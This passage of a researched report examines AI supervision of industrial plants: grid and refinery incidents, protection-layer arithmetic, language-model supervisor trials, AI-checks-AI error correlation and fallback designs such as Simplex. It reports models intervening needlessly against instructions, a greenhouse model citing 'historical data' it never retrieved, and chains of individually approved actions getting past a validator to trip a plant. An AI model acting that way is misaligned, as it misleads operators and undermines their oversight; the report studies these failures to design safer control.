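Yet the operators had about five hours, far longer than most process safety times. They ran out of time because they didn't find the cause. HSE found that the screens gave no overview of the process and recommended displays that compare how much material enters and leaves the equipment. Such a display could have shown that the column was blocked even while the valve's reading was wrong. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators could have shut it down without knowing which valve had stuck.

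### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the collapse at less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of Europe's grid operators, gives the main steps:

- **12:32:57:** 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada.
- **12:33:16:** Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz.
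- **12:33:17:** A further 928 MW disconnected across several provinces.
- **12:33:19:** The peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- **12:33:21:** All the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected.

The cause was high voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. But some of them had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. When these disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. According to an extract from the panel's report, posted on the Gruizlegal blog (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. That is shorter than the 27 seconds a distracted person may need to take over a car.

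Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, and grid operators connected them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was in use. ENTSO-E reports that manual switching took too long for operators to connect the rest.

Voltages had varied noticeably since 10:30, and shortly after noon the grid went through two episodes of oscillation. ENTSO-E describes the operators' measures against the oscillations as successful, but those measures also raised the voltage. During the oscillations, operators had to disconnect some reactors because the voltage was low, and they needed those reactors minutes later.

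EPRI, a US research institute, is more critical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and warns that so many can leave operators less aware of the grid's condition. The software that checks whether a grid is secure typically runs every five or ten minutes, so operators who switch equipment quickly can make more changes before it has checked the last ones. EPRI also considers the measures against the oscillations relatively ineffective. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies that own power stations, paid for the review and have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's part. ENTSO-E represents grid operators, although its panel included regulators and was led by grid operators from unaffected countries. Both reports say that Spain relied heavily on manual switching.

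AI did not control the refinery or the grid, so these accidents are not evidence about how AI fails. The blackout shows that some disturbances need an automatic response, but that response could be a fixed rule, such as connecting a reactor when the voltage passes a limit. ENTSO-E says the solutions are already technically feasible.

Automation also has to suit the fault. In Spain and Portugal, automatic systems disconnected customers as planned but did not stop the grid from collapsing. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but it can make high voltage worse because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

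### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how much safety an operator adds. They start with how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard, or protection layer, fails to stop it. At the heated tank, the calculation might use these values:

- The temperature control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
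- The operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten.
- The safety system fails one time in 100.

The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years. An owner with 100 such tanks would expect an accident about once a century.

If the fault develops too quickly for the operator to act, the operator's chance of failure is 1. The accident rate becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one accident per tank every 1,000 years. An owner of 100 tanks would expect one every decade. The safety system would have to be ten times as reliable to compensate.

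The operator also can't be credited as a safeguard when the alarms come from the AI that failed. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose an AI runs the tank and also decides when to alert the operator. A faulty thermocouple reads 60 °C when the water is at 80 °C, so the AI keeps adding steam and raises no alarm. Even an operator who responds to 99% of alarms would miss this fault.

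Beedle applies the same rule to an ordinary controller. In the worked example, a vessel can overfill because its level controller fails or because an operator makes a mistake during start-up. The high-level alarm comes from the same controller, so Beedle gives the alarm no credit if the controller's failure is the cause, and the usual credit of 0.1 if the operator's mistake is the cause.

An AI's failure may silence the alarms only some of the time. If it does so half the time, the operator's overall chance of failure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

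| Share of control failures that also silence the alarm | Operator's chance of failure | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 10,000 years |
| One in ten | 0.19 | about 5,300 years |
| Half | 0.55 | about 1,800 years |
| All | 1.00 | 1,000 years |

Even if only one failure in ten is shared, the accident rate nearly doubles. A separate thermocouple with its own fixed alarm would restore most of the operator's credit. ENEOS kept its tower's existing alarms when the AI took over the valves, which is sensible as long as those alarms don't depend on the same sensors as the AI.

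*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a guide on Control.com, gives the conditions for counting an operator as a protection layer. The person who responds must not have caused the problem and must be able to finish within the process safety time. The alarm must be clear, with written steps and a trained operator, and the owner needs evidence that operators can carry out the response. The first condition means that Beedle's credit for the start-up mistake holds only if someone other than the person who made it answers the alarm.

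Evidence that operators can respond in time is harder to get than a written procedure. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) compares ways to collect this evidence, including expert judgement based on operators' frequent practice at troubleshooting. Operators get less of that practice in normal work when the AI rarely fails, so the owner would have to arrange practice for them.

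### Are the customary values right?

The three values in the tank example are conventional, and each has some support in published guidance.

According to Beedle, IEC 61511 is the basis for assuming 0.1 dangerous failures a year for an ordinary control loop. That rate may be too pessimistic, because a complex with 200 loops would then have 20 dangerous failures a year, and Beedle doubts that this matches experience. Discussions with plant teams and records of how often safety systems had to act suggested that 0.1 is towards the high end. But this check was informal, and Beedle still advises against using 0.01 for an ordinary loop.

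The 0.1 figure for operator error is based more on caution than on measurement. Beedle quotes British guidance for major-hazard sites under which a company may not use a generic human-error figure below 0.1 unless it has justified the figure for local conditions. Detailed analysis of a task can support a lower value, though Beedle finds values much below 0.01 difficult to defend. Even 0.1 may be too low during an alarm flood, because an operator who receives an alarm every five seconds will probably miss far more than one in ten.

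A safety system's failure probability of 0.01 is a design target, which the owner has to meet through the system's design and regular testing. IEC 61511 groups safety functions into levels by failure probability. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and level 2 covers those from 0.01 down to 0.001.

Beedle reports that for a single hazardous event that could kill a worker, companies typically aim for no more than one accident every 10,000 to one million years. The tank in the example only just meets the loosest target with the operator's help, and without it accidents would be ten times as frequent as that target allows.

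Learned controllers have no customary failure rate. The AI in the earlier example, which gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, makes about 3.5 errors a year. It would match the 0.1 a year for an ordinary loop only if at most one in 35 of those errors were dangerous. An owner could still use 0.1, but the calculation would look more precise than the evidence justifies.

Beedle complains more broadly that LOPA often overstates the risk, because analysts choose cautious numbers and give no credit to safeguards that are almost independent. For instance, two loops in the same control system may share very little hardware that could disable both. An AI that both controls and monitors a plant could lead analysts to understate the risk, because the two functions might appear as separate programs on a diagram but rely on the same sensors and have learned the same wrong model of the plant.

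### Earlier warnings

Several vendors now sell software that predicts an alarm before it goes off. The best-documented trial is the one Ford cited for Honeywell, which involved a delayed coker at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. A delayed coker heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products.

Boiler trouble can lower the unit's steam pressure, which may trip a compressor and shut the unit down. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) explains that a warning from the AI, which only advises operators, gives them time to cut off steam to less important equipment first.

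The published warning times are hard to reconcile. Honeywell (2025) reported preliminary results for five predicted events, with an average warning of 12 minutes. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, gave a range of 10 to 18 minutes. Two months later, Ford wrote "up to 10 minutes". If 10 minutes was the maximum, the average could not have been 12. The figures may come from different periods or versions of the model, but nobody has explained the difference.

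Klein's account is the most useful because it comes from the plant, although Klein gave it at Honeywell's own user conference. Operators had acted on at least two of the warnings. The refinery dropped another model in the pilot, which predicted levels in the coke drums with 75% accuracy, because the decision to switch drums depended on conditions the model didn't cover. That suggests the engineers were willing to reject a tool that didn't help. Klein also said that accuracy for the steam warnings "increased by 85%", which could mean that 85% of the predictions were right or that accuracy improved by 85% from an unknown starting point.

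Five successful predictions are too few to show how reliable the software is. Even if there were only five pressure drops and the software caught all of them, a tool that catches just 55% of drops would have a 5% chance of doing the same. The accounts also don't give the number of false warnings. If the software made a prediction every ten minutes and 1% of its predictions were false warnings, operators would get about ten a week. With ten real pressure drops a year, fewer than one warning in 50 would be genuine, and the tool would add to the alarm problem.

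To support the claim, Honeywell or TotalEnergies could publish a log for a period chosen in advance, with:

- every pressure drop, including those the software missed
- every false warning
- the warning time for each event, since an average of 12 minutes could include several warnings of only three
- what the operators did, and how often the compressor kept running compared with similar drops before the trial

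They should also compare the AI with a simple calculation. Klein said the model improved when engineers added features such as how fast the pressure was changing and how far it was from the threshold. Those two numbers give a forecast without AI. If the pressure is 4 bar above the alarm threshold and falling by 0.3 bar a minute, the alarm is about 13 minutes away. The AI might well do better, especially when the fall speeds up or slows down, but the published results don't show by how much.

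TotalEnergies also wants more warning time. Control Global reported in 2025 that the company's original target was 10 to 15 minutes, but the team thought 15 to 25 would be better. Other vendors have published even less performance data. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a vendor announcement from September 2026, describes software at more than 30 plants that detects problems before conventional alarms do, but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

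Even a good predictor can't warn of a fault before there is any sign of it. At Port Arthur, trouble at the boilers can show up before the coker runs short of steam, but a steam valve that suddenly sticks open may give no early sign. At the small tank, software that detected the fault the moment it began would give the operator 52 seconds more than the ordinary alarm does.

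## Can an AI take over the operator's supervisory work?

If operators can't keep up with an AI-managed plant, the owner could hand their supervisory work to another AI. In simulations, language models have prevented most of the shutdowns that faults would otherwise have caused. In the most thorough trial, though, good conventional control prevented all such shutdowns and made more product, while the models often changed things they should have left alone. Having one AI check another also helps less than you would expect from multiplying their error rates, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

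### The Tennessee Eastman trial

In Alhazmi's trial, each language model supervised the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant for 48 simulated hours at a time. The plant is hard to supervise because its reactor gives off heat and is unstable without control. A compressor also sends unreacted gas back to the start, so a change in one vessel can cause trouble in another hours later.

The models could change the setpoints of the plant's basic control loops and switch on two groups of more advanced loops. The composition loops correct the mix of raw materials, and the override loops cut production when reactor pressure approaches its limit. Of the four ready-made procedures, one cut production by 25%, one cut it by 50%, one lowered the pressure, and one took the plant to its lowest stable rate.

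The validator, the program that checked each action, ran its six-hour simulation twice, with the action and without it. Besides enforcing its fixed limits, it rejected any change to setpoints or loops that would:

- cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid, or bring a trip forward by more than six minutes
- take the reactor within 25 kPa of its pressure limit or 3 °C of its temperature limit, if doing nothing would leave a larger margin

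After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once. If that failed too, nothing changed.

Alhazmi used 13 scenarios. In five, the basic loops were sufficient, so the right decision was to do nothing. In another five, the basic loops let the reactor's pressure rise until the plant tripped, but the advanced loops could prevent this. In the last three, the plant had to make a different grade of product, which the basic loops also couldn't handle. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three different sets of measurement noise, giving 39 episodes per supervisor.

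The language models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, run at high and low reasoning effort, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Alhazmi compared them with three alternatives. Reduced control had only the basic loops, and full conventional control had the advanced loops on from the start. The scripted supervisor followed nine fixed alarm rules but had the same information, actions and validator as the language models.

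| Supervisor | Trips (39 episodes) | Episodes with needless action (of 15) | Final diagnosis correct (of 39) | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control | 15 | 0 | – | 754 m³ |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 m³ |
| Scripted supervisor | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 m³ |
| Sonnet-5, high effort (main model) | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 m³ |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 m³ |
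| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 m³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 m³ |

The four language-model configurations tripped the plant in 3 of 156 episodes, compared with 15 of 39 under reduced control. But nine fixed rules and full conventional control did just as well as the language models.

The advanced loops were probably the main reason the plant kept running. In a separate set of simulated disturbances, Alhazmi used no language model and responded to every fault by switching on the override loops at the first opportunity. This kept the plant running in every case. So in the dangerous scenarios, the language model mainly turned on controls that engineers had already built. Alhazmi started with these loops off because real plants often leave them in manual or have composition analysers out of service. But a language model can't make a composition loop work if its analyser is broken.

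The main model also produced 11% less than full conventional control. In the dangerous scenarios, it fed the reactor about 19% less raw material and kept peak pressure slightly lower, averaging 2,774 kPa instead of 2,797. Full conventional control, which engineers had tuned for this plant, could run closer to the limit of 3,000 kPa.

The language models were clearly better than the rules at diagnosis. The main model ended with a correct diagnosis in 26 of 39 episodes, compared with 3 for the scripted supervisor. Its first diagnosis was right in only 10 episodes, so an operator who used it as an adviser would have to know that its first answer was usually wrong.

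Small changes in the model's input also mattered. An early version of the summary it received listed the target and measured grades but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the model took no action on the grade and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. The engineer who writes the summary therefore partly decides which problems the AI will deal with.

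### Needless intervention

The models acted in 40 of the 60 episodes in which they should have done nothing. They had instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and an exact forecast of what would happen over the next six hours if they did nothing. The scripted supervisor acted needlessly in 4 of 15 such episodes.

Only one of those 40 interventions tripped the plant, but self-correcting disturbances may be far more common than dangerous ones. The models prevented 59 of 60 trips in the dangerous scenarios and caused one trip in 60 self-correcting episodes. At those rates, a plant with more than 59 self-correcting disturbances for every dangerous one would trip more often with the AI than with the basic loops alone. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single trip, and the main model caused none.

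Alhazmi suggests a rule that blocks the AI from acting when the plant is forecast to stay within its limits and on target. In a small pilot with DeepSeek's model, a cautious version of this rule cut the time the AI ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. If that result holds more widely, restraining the AI would return much of the supervisory work to the operator.

### How five acceptable actions caused a trip

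The trip in a harmless scenario happened under GLM-5.2. From the second hour, the feed's composition varied randomly, which the basic loops could handle. The reactor's pressure was still near its normal 2,705 kPa when the model diagnosed a combination of faults.

Between hours 4.0 and 9.6, it switched on the override loops, cut production by 25%, switched on the composition loops, and changed setpoints for the reactor and its pressure. Together, these changes made the liquid levels downstream swing widely. At hour 16.5, the level in the stripper, a column that purifies the liquid product, fell too low and the plant tripped.

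The validator accepted all five actions. It checked only six hours ahead, and the trip came almost seven hours after the last action. It also compared each action with doing nothing further in a plant that the earlier actions had already disturbed.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a buffer tank is 60% full, and the plant trips if it runs empty:

1. A first change drains the tank by 3 percentage points an hour. The six-hour forecast ends at 42%, so the change passes.
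2. Two hours later, with the tank at 54%, a second change doubles the rate. The new forecast ends at 18%, so this change passes too.
3. Nine hours after the second change, the tank is empty, unless someone has reversed one of the changes.

The stripper's level triggered all three trips in the trial. The validator applied a safety margin to pressure and temperature but not to levels. In one of the other trips, Sonnet-5 at low effort attributed the problem to a sticking valve and switched on the composition loops too late. In the third, GLM-5.2 identified the right cause, but half an hour later changed its diagnosis to a feed loss that hadn't happened. Alhazmi reports that the validator rejected nothing in any of the three episodes, but elsewhere mentions two rejections in the episode with the supposed sticking valve.

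The trial gives little evidence that the validator helped. When Alhazmi removed it, the main model still completed all 39 episodes without a trip.

Rosenthal found a similar weakness on the simulated distillation column, where a checking program looked 30 minutes ahead. When the language model's purity targets began to drift, the program accepted the first steps because each looked safe on its own. It blocked later steps, which reduced the worst errors by more than 90%. But it then held the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted, and rejected the model's attempt to return to the correct purity.

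A longer forecast might have prevented the trip under GLM-5.2, but on a real plant, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Alhazmi recommends checking whole sequences of actions and comparing the plant's response with the prediction. If the two diverge, fixed logic or an operator should take over.

### What the trial leaves open

Alhazmi's forecasts were better than any real plant could have, because the simulator started from the plant's exact condition and was given the disturbance under way. Alhazmi did this on purpose, so that nobody could blame the models' mistakes on a bad forecast. This makes the models' failures more convincing and their successes less so. The scenarios also included no faulty sensors or valves, so they didn't test a case like the heated tank's thermocouple reading five degrees low.

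The trial covered one process and had no human operators for comparison. Experienced operators might have intervened less often, or they might have missed the dangerous disturbances. The scripted supervisor is a poor substitute for them because it almost never found the cause. Each model had only one attempt at each combination of scenario and noise. Even if the episodes were a fair sample of real disturbances, zero trips in 39 episodes would be compatible with a true trip rate of up to about 7%.

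### Other trials of language-model supervisors

A second trial on a simulated plant had more varied faults and worse results. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor feeding a distillation column, with 20 scenarios that included failed pumps, leaks, lost cooling and a faulty pressure sensor. Without a supervisor, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With three of the four language models supervising in the main set-up, it stopped in five to eight. The fourth and smallest model did much worse unless the researchers added strict checks.

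The models did best when a pump failed and they only had to start the spare, which a simple automatic switch can also do. Losing the condenser's cooling was much harder to handle. In those four scenarios, no single action available to the models could keep the plant within its limits, so the sensible decision was to call for help or shut down. The models could also make things worse. When a drum was leaking, one model lowered its target level, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes when there was no supervisor.

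Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the models worked, so slow decisions did not cause the harm they could in a real plant. If one pump fails, this plant stops in about seven minutes, and the slowest combination of model and checks averaged 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision. Because detecting the fault also takes time, that combination would probably decide too late. The fastest combination took eight seconds.

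*OperAItor* did not test an equivalent of Alhazmi's scripted supervisor or full conventional control, so it shows that a language model can be better than no supervisor, but not that a plant needs a language model. *From Detection to Action* (2026) reports that small language models found valid recovery actions for a simulated mixing unit and a simulated stirred tank, again with fixed rules checking the actions first.

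Physical trials have been much smaller. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), language models controlled the temperature of a laboratory device with two heaters about as well as a PID controller did. In *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), GPT-4o ran the heater and fan in a greenhouse the size of a large box, with a live plant inside. The temperature followed the target reasonably well.

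In that greenhouse, the researchers once asked the model to base its decision on records of an earlier experiment, but it couldn't retrieve them. It set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan anyway, and cited "historical data" in its explanation. The log showed that it had no such data, so an operator who read only the explanation would have missed the failure.

Tests in buildings have been slightly larger. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of AI for heating and cooling, finds that the evidence from real buildings comes mainly from one office programme. The programme reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks, which is too short to cover a full year's weather. Overheating is also much less dangerous in an office than in a reactor. The Borouge pilot was in a real chemical plant, but the companies haven't published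 how often its agent was wrong.

### Can a second AI check the first?

An owner could add a second AI to catch the supervising AI's mistakes. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, together they will miss 1% of faults (10% × 10%). If they always miss the same faults, together they will still miss 10%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. If the two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

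p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

When both are 10%, this equals 1% + 9% × ρ. The table's two middle rows use average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured when models judged whether statements were true.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
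| Always miss the same faults | 1 | 10% |

At these correlations, the second checker still catches more than half of what the first one misses. But the same-family pair would make about four times as many joint misses as an owner who assumed independence would expect.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing the second AI from a different company made little difference. With one way of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false statements when the models came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The second checker's accuracy can matter more than its family, because a checker from another family may make mistakes that are less correlated with the first AI's but also make more of them. If it misses 15% of faults instead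 of 10%, both checkers miss 4.3% of faults even at the lower correlation of 0.26, which is no better than the same-family pair in the table.

Better models may not solve this problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but a second one checking it may be less likely to catch those that remain.

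### Adding more checkers

With nine checkers, an owner might expect joint mistakes to disappear almost entirely. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

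With more models and the same correlation, the number could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent models would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements, though whether a valve is blocked is less open to interpretation.

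Even measuring the correlation between pairs of models can be misleading. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same competition maths questions. All of them failed on 5.2% of the questions, but the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 questions, and an error in the answer key would make every model appear to fail. Still, the gap suggests that models all fail together more often than pairwise correlations indicate.

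Majority voting can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it.

A plant could instead stop an action whenever any checker flags it. This would catch every bad decision that at least one checker detects, but the checkers' false alarms would add up. In the earlier example, the AI makes one wrong decision in 10,000. If each checker independently flags 1% of the correct decisions, two checkers would raise about 200 false alarms for that one error, and nine would raise about 865. Someone, probably the operator, would then have to decide which alarms were justified.

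### AI checkers in a plant

Most of this evidence comes from written questions, and faults in a plant may produce different correlations. *OperAItor* is the closest test, because a language model reviewed each action before the simulated plant carried it out. The reviewer was a second copy of the model that proposed the action. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopping.

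| Model | No review | Review by the same model | Check by simulation | Check by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding once per event | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 |

Review by the same model prevented one stop in one case and was followed by two more stops in two others. Each scenario ran only once per combination, so differences this small could be due to chance. The models were also small, and stronger ones might review better. Still, the results don't suggest that the reviewing copy caught most of the first copy's mistakes.

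In one scenario, a vent on the reactor gradually lost capacity. GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint, which kept the plant running until the fault cleared. But these changes drained a drum downstream, and the plant stopped anyway. This happened with and without the reviewing model. As in the trip under GLM-5.2, the harm came from a series of actions and appeared in a different part of the plant from the original fault.

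Two AIs can also fail together because they read the same instruments. If the supervisor and its checker both rely on the heated tank's faulty thermocouple, both will conclude that the tank is fine, even if different companies built them. A checker that also read the safety system's thermocouple could detect the difference, but so could a fixed rule that compares the two readings.

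## What keeps a plant safe when its operators cannot follow the AI?

An operator doesn't have to understand everything an AI does if none of the actions available to it can cause serious harm. Suppose the AI raises the heated tank's setpoint from 60 °C to 63 °C and the operator doesn't know why. If engineers have established that the tank is safe between 55 °C and 65 °C, and the AI can't choose a setpoint outside that range, the change affects the steam bill but not anyone's safety.

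Engineers still have to understand the plant well enough to choose the limits, but they can do that in advance, with time to calculate and test, while an operator has to judge each decision as it happens. Sharma and Pursiainen accept fully automatic operation where people are too slow to act, as long as the system's design assures its safety. DNV (2024), a Norwegian risk-management and certification company, lists several barriers that could provide that assurance for AI in the petroleum industry, including restrictions on operation, independent detection of unsafe conditions and independent control functions.

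### Limits on what the AI may change

The simplest barrier is a list of what the AI may change and by how much. At the tank, the AI might be allowed to move the setpoint between 55 °C and 65 °C, by no more than 1 °C every ten minutes, and to change nothing else. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this, and engineers can check those lines however complicated the AI is.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) shows how much work a list of limits can take. Its AI, BCOOLER, ran the chillers supplying cold water to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of each chiller's water and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the results, such as the temperature in a shared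 pipe.

BCOOLER could guarantee that its settings stayed within their 59 limits because it only had to check them before sending them. The results of those settings also depended on the weather, the demand for cooling and the state of the equipment. BCOOLER therefore predicted what each possible action would do over the next 15 minutes and discarded any that seemed likely to break a limit, which works only if the predictions are right.

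Early on, the model could not be used to tell safe settings from harmful ones. The buildings' old rule-based controller had kept many settings the same throughout the training data, so the model learned to ignore the settings and predict from everything else. Its average error still looked good. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time, for instance from two chillers to one, and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected.

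A limit on the AI's actions is much more reliable than a limit on the results of those actions. Where a result could injure someone, the plant needs a safeguard that measures that result directly.

### An independent safety system

The safety instrumented system keeps the plant safe when operators cannot follow the AI. At the tank, it responds the same way to a bad control policy, a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. It stays independent of the AI only while the AI cannot change its logic or move its valve.

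*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design in which AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, which helps operators understand the situation. The emergency shutdown runs separately on conventional safety logic, so a wrong prediction could mislead the operators but would not stop the shutdown from working.

A trip is still a poor way to deal with everyday mistakes, because it stops production and may kill a farm's living stock. The expected number of accidents also rises in proportion to how often the safety system has to act, so if the AI relies on trips ten times as often, the plant loses much of the safety system's protection. Something should correct the AI's mistakes before a trip is needed.

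### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex design pairs a complex controller with a second one that is simple enough for engineers to verify. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could test new control software without endangering the equipment. The complex controller runs the plant most of the time. A small program monitors the plant and switches control to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state that the simple controller could not keep safe.

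Suppose an AI controls the flow into a buffer tank that trips at 95% full. The backup controller has one job, which is to close the inlet valve. The switching rule is

switch if h + e + r × (T + s) ≥ 95

Here h is the measured level, e is the largest error in the measurement (2 percentage points), and r is the fastest the level could rise (2 points a minute, with the inlet wide open and the outlet blocked). T is the time between checks (1 minute), and s is the time the inlet valve takes to close (3 minutes). The backup must therefore take over when h reaches 95 − 2 − 2 × (1 + 3) = 85%.

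In a bad case, the display shows 84% when the tank is at 86%. The program leaves the AI in charge, and the AI immediately opens the inlet fully. A minute later the tank is at 88%, the display shows 86%, and the backup takes over. The level rises by at most another 6 points while the valve closes, so it stops at or below 94%.

The rule doesn't depend on what the AI intends or how it works, because r already assumes the worst it could do. The threshold depends on the equipment and on how much authority the AI has:

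| Tank | Backup takes over at |
|---|---|
| As above | 85% |
| Half the maximum rate of rise | 89% |
| Level sensor wrong by up to 5 points | 82% |
| Inlet valve takes 10 minutes to close | 71% |

Limiting how fast the AI can fill the tank lets it use more of the tank. A slow valve reduces how much it can use, and replacing the valve might increase production more than improving the AI. The program also needs a lower threshold for returning control, say 75%, or control would keep switching back and forth between the two controllers.

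The Simplex rule avoids the weakness that let GLM-5.2 trip the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant through a series of individually acceptable actions. The validator in that simulation checked whether each new action would cause trouble within six hours. The Simplex rule repeatedly checks whether the backup can still rescue the plant, however many small steps led to the current level. In the earlier example of the tank that slowly drained empty, the same numbers would give a lower threshold of 10%, and the backup would have closed the outlet about seven hours after the second change.

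Protecting a whole plant is much harder than protecting one tank. Engineers need a backup controller that can handle temperature, pressure and level together, and they have to work out every combination of the three from which it can recover. A common method is to find a Lyapunov function, which combines all the measurements into a single number, and prove that this number keeps falling while the backup is in control. Finding such a function for a large nonlinear plant can be very difficult, and the proof holds only for the engineers' model of the plant.

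### Handover when the model is uncertain

An AI can also give up control because it doesn't know what will happen. BCOOLER estimated this with ten neural networks that learned from the same data but started from different random values. If the ten predictions were far apart, the software treated the action as uncertain. It accepted an action only if

average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

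For example, the limit on the water temperature might be 45 °F (about 7 °C), and the networks might predict an average of 44.2 °F for an action. If the standard deviation is 0.5 °F, adding it to the average gives 44.7 °F, and the action passes. If it is 1.2 °F, the total is 45.4 °F, and the software rejects the action.

BCOOLER automatically returned control to the building's rule-based controller when no acceptable action remained or when it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. A person had to turn the AI back on.

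Ten networks can agree and still be wrong if they all use readings from the same drifting sensor, or if their training data contained nothing like the current conditions. Using one language model to check another has the same problem. Uncertainty estimates can catch some unfamiliar situations, but they can't replace a check that uses different information.

BCOOLER also deliberately took risks to learn. In 5% of its decisions, about 14 on each full day in control, it favoured actions whose effect on energy use was uncertain, though it still applied the limits first. That seems reasonable for a building's cooling, but the owner of a chemical reactor would have to decide whether the extra knowledge was worth the risk.

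Gaube and colleagues point out that handing control to rules is easier than handing it to a person, who must first understand what is going on. Where no simple controller can run the process for long, the plant may need an intermediate step. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, describes one in an article on research at the Norwegian research institute NORCE. Under Safe Mode Management, an automated drilling system that meets something unexpected moves to a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the driller. This gives the driller time to assess the situation before taking over.

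### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres are a well-known case of an AI moving from giving advice to direct control within limits. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, and operators decided whether to use them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much of their time, and they asked whether the system could do it alone.

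By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sent its choice from the cloud to the site. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The AI discards actions in which it has little confidence.
- It checks actions against limits that the operators defined, and the control system on site checks them again against its own.
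- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking a limit.
- If it does, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state.
- Control passes over smoothly, to avoid sudden changes.
- The AI in the cloud and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

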